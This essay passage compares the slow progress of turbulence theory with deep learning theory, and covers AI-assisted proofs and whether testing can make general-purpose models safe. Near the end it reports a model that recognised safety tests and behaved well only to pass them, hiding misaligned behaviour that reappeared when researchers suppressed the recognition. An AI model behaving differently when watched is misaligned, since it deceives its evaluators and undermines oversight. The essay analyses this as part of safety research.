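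*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original aim of full understanding and reports progress in finding simpler circuits that still faithfully explain what a network does. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted what their theories would be good for. Turbulence is another example, since a model of contagion that physicists had developed for other purposes explained how turbulence begins in a pipe.

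Commercial pressure may not favour explanation. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that methods which scale well often keep improving with more data and computing power, which reduces the need to know why they work. Similarly, engineers who had a good fitted formula for pipe friction didn't need a derivation.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, and both could be right. Simon and colleagues make a good case that theorists will explain many averages, while Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly doubt that anyone will fully explain a particular network.

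### How much does one slow problem prove?

Turbulence has resisted theory for more than a century even though its equations were known, but this is weak evidence that deep learning will resist theory too. People choose turbulence for such comparisons because it is famous for being unsolved. Horace Lamb paired turbulence with quantum electrodynamics in 1932, and physicists had a very accurate theory of quantum electrodynamics by about 1950. Someone in 1932 who picked one of Lamb's two problems at random as a guide to other hard problems would have had an even chance of picking the one that was solved within 20 years.

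Suppose we think it equally likely that 80 per cent or only 20 per cent of problems like turbulence resist theory for a century. If turbulence were a random example of these problems, its century without a theory would be four times as likely under the higher figure, and we should raise our confidence in that figure from 50 to 80 per cent.

Now suppose instead that turbulence is the slowest of ten such problems. The chance that at least one of the ten takes a century is almost 1 on the first view and

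$$1-0.8^{10}=0.89$$

on the second. Finding one slow case is then almost equally likely either way, and confidence in the first view should rise only to 53 per cent. With three problems instead of ten it should rise to 67 per cent. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show that a single famous case should change a forecast much less than its fame suggests.

The delays within turbulence also range from 3 years to more than 130, depending on how one divides the problem. In deep learning, theorists explained neural collapse about a year after its discovery. A theory that predicts the training path at the edge of stability came nearly four years after the phenomenon was observed. Hestness and colleagues measured in 2017 how loss scales with data, and Cagnetta and colleagues derived exponents for language in 2026. These examples are biased in the opposite direction, because they are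 all successes. Nobody can yet explain, for example, why sharpness tends to rise during the training of realistic networks, or why some training methods consistently beat others.

Turbulence shows that knowing a system's exact equations, and being able to compute what follows from them, doesn't guarantee a theory even within a century. People who expect a theory of deep learning mainly because we know the update rule therefore have reason to be noticeably less confident. Everyone else has reason to expect a theory to take slightly longer, and to make a separate forecast for each question.

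Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade. One of them, predicting scaling exponents, already looks feasible. Others, such as what counts as a "feature" of a network or when two networks have learned similar things, are not yet precise questions. These could take much longer, because researchers first have to agree on what they are asking.

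### Can AI shorten the wait?

Most of these delays date from when people did all the work. In 2026, AI agents found the proof of blow-up in a forced fluid in 88 hours, but AI has so far not derived the intermittency exponents or a rational closure. One likely reason is that the blow-up problem had an exact statement, so a computer could check each attempt, while nobody has stated a theorem whose proof would count as an explanation of intermittency.

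Deep learning theory lies somewhere between these cases. An AI system can propose a formula for an exponent or a training path and test it by training networks, without a human judging the result. A good fit would confirm the formula's predictions but not necessarily explain why they are right, so AI may speed up the discovery of accurate formulas more than it speeds up understanding.

Gamburd describes that second wait for the blow-up proof. The proof ran to 166 pages, with 616,000 lines of computer-checked code, and soon after its release he knew of nobody who had read it in full. Lei and Ren's readable version followed within months, so the wait was short in this case. Gamburd expects such waits to get longer, because companies train their systems to satisfy a proof checker, which accepts unreadable proofs as readily as clear ones. By contrast, Tristan Buckmaster, who had also worked with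 AI, explained the main ideas of his and Levent Alpöge's related work to Terence Tao in half an hour by telephone.

Sometimes AI supplies the explanation itself. Giorgio Parisi, who helped develop the multifractal picture of turbulence, and Francesco Zamponi had puzzled for years over why two different descriptions of a phenomenon gave the same result. Spektrum's *Nobelpreisträger löst Physik-Rätsel mit KI* reports that an AI model provided the decisive idea.

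Such help is becoming more widely available. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test made up of problems from unpublished results in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert about a day to solve. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60 per cent of them, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90 per cent. However, physicists had already posed and solved these problems, and a theory of deep learning also requires someone to find the right questions.

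The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers will soon produce solutions in physics that no physicist can understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) also describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, in which chess grandmasters studied positions chosen to convey ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they had partly understood the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely.

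In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory. The blow-up proof five months later makes that assumption less safe. Their other point still holds, because people who have to oversee an AI system need a theory they can follow themselves.

### Flying without a theory

AI safety may not need a full theory of deep learning, since aviation never had a full theory of turbulence. Kovac (2026), in *What does OpenAI’s blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?*, asked engineers what the discovery of blow-up would change for them. "Not much," answered Justin Beroz, whose company specialises in turbulence. He said engineers always settle questions of drag and lift by experiment. Florian Schaefer of New York University added that the Navier-Stokes equations are an approximation that works well enough within a certain range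 of conditions.

Several things make this approach safe for aircraft. Designers know which quantities matter, such as speed, altitude and the angle of the wing, and pilots keep these within tested limits. Engineers use similarity laws to work out when a model in a wind tunnel represents the real aircraft. As a safety margin, an airliner's structure must also bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service.

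Some AI systems meet similar conditions. A network that supplies the missing stress in a flow simulation can be safe for flows like those in its training data, if engineers check its results and can fall back on an older model. The same is true of a network that reads postcodes on envelopes, where the inputs vary little and a mistake only delays a letter. For systems like these, testing and monitoring may be enough, and a theory would mainly save money.

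The precedent is much weaker for a general-purpose model that can receive any text and take actions on a computer. Nobody has a short list of quantities that define the conditions it was tested under, so nobody can tell when it is operating outside them. Engineers can also measure a wing's safety margin by increasing the load until something breaks, but such a model has no obvious counterpart to that load.

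Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that could still mean about 300,000 failures daily. Ruling out more than one a day with the same confidence would take about three billion tests that resemble real use. One cannot safely extrapolate from typical behaviour either. Even in turbulence, where the equations are known, the formulas that work for ordinary fluctuations fail for extreme ones.

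A model, unlike a wing, may also behave differently because it is being tested. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

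This case supports the view that partial understanding can be enough, because the researchers repaired a broken test without a theory of the whole network. But they had to suspect the problem before they could look for it. The correction was also incomplete, so even 8 per cent may not be the rate in ordinary use.

Accurate scaling exponents would help companies plan their training runs but would reveal little about rare failures. A more useful result for safety would be a counterpart to the similarity laws of fluids, a rule for when a model's behaviour in tests carries over to its behaviour in use. Such a rule could be found without a complete theory. Reynolds found by experiment roughly where turbulence can begin to persist in a pipe, and engineers used his figure for more than a century before anyone explained the transition.
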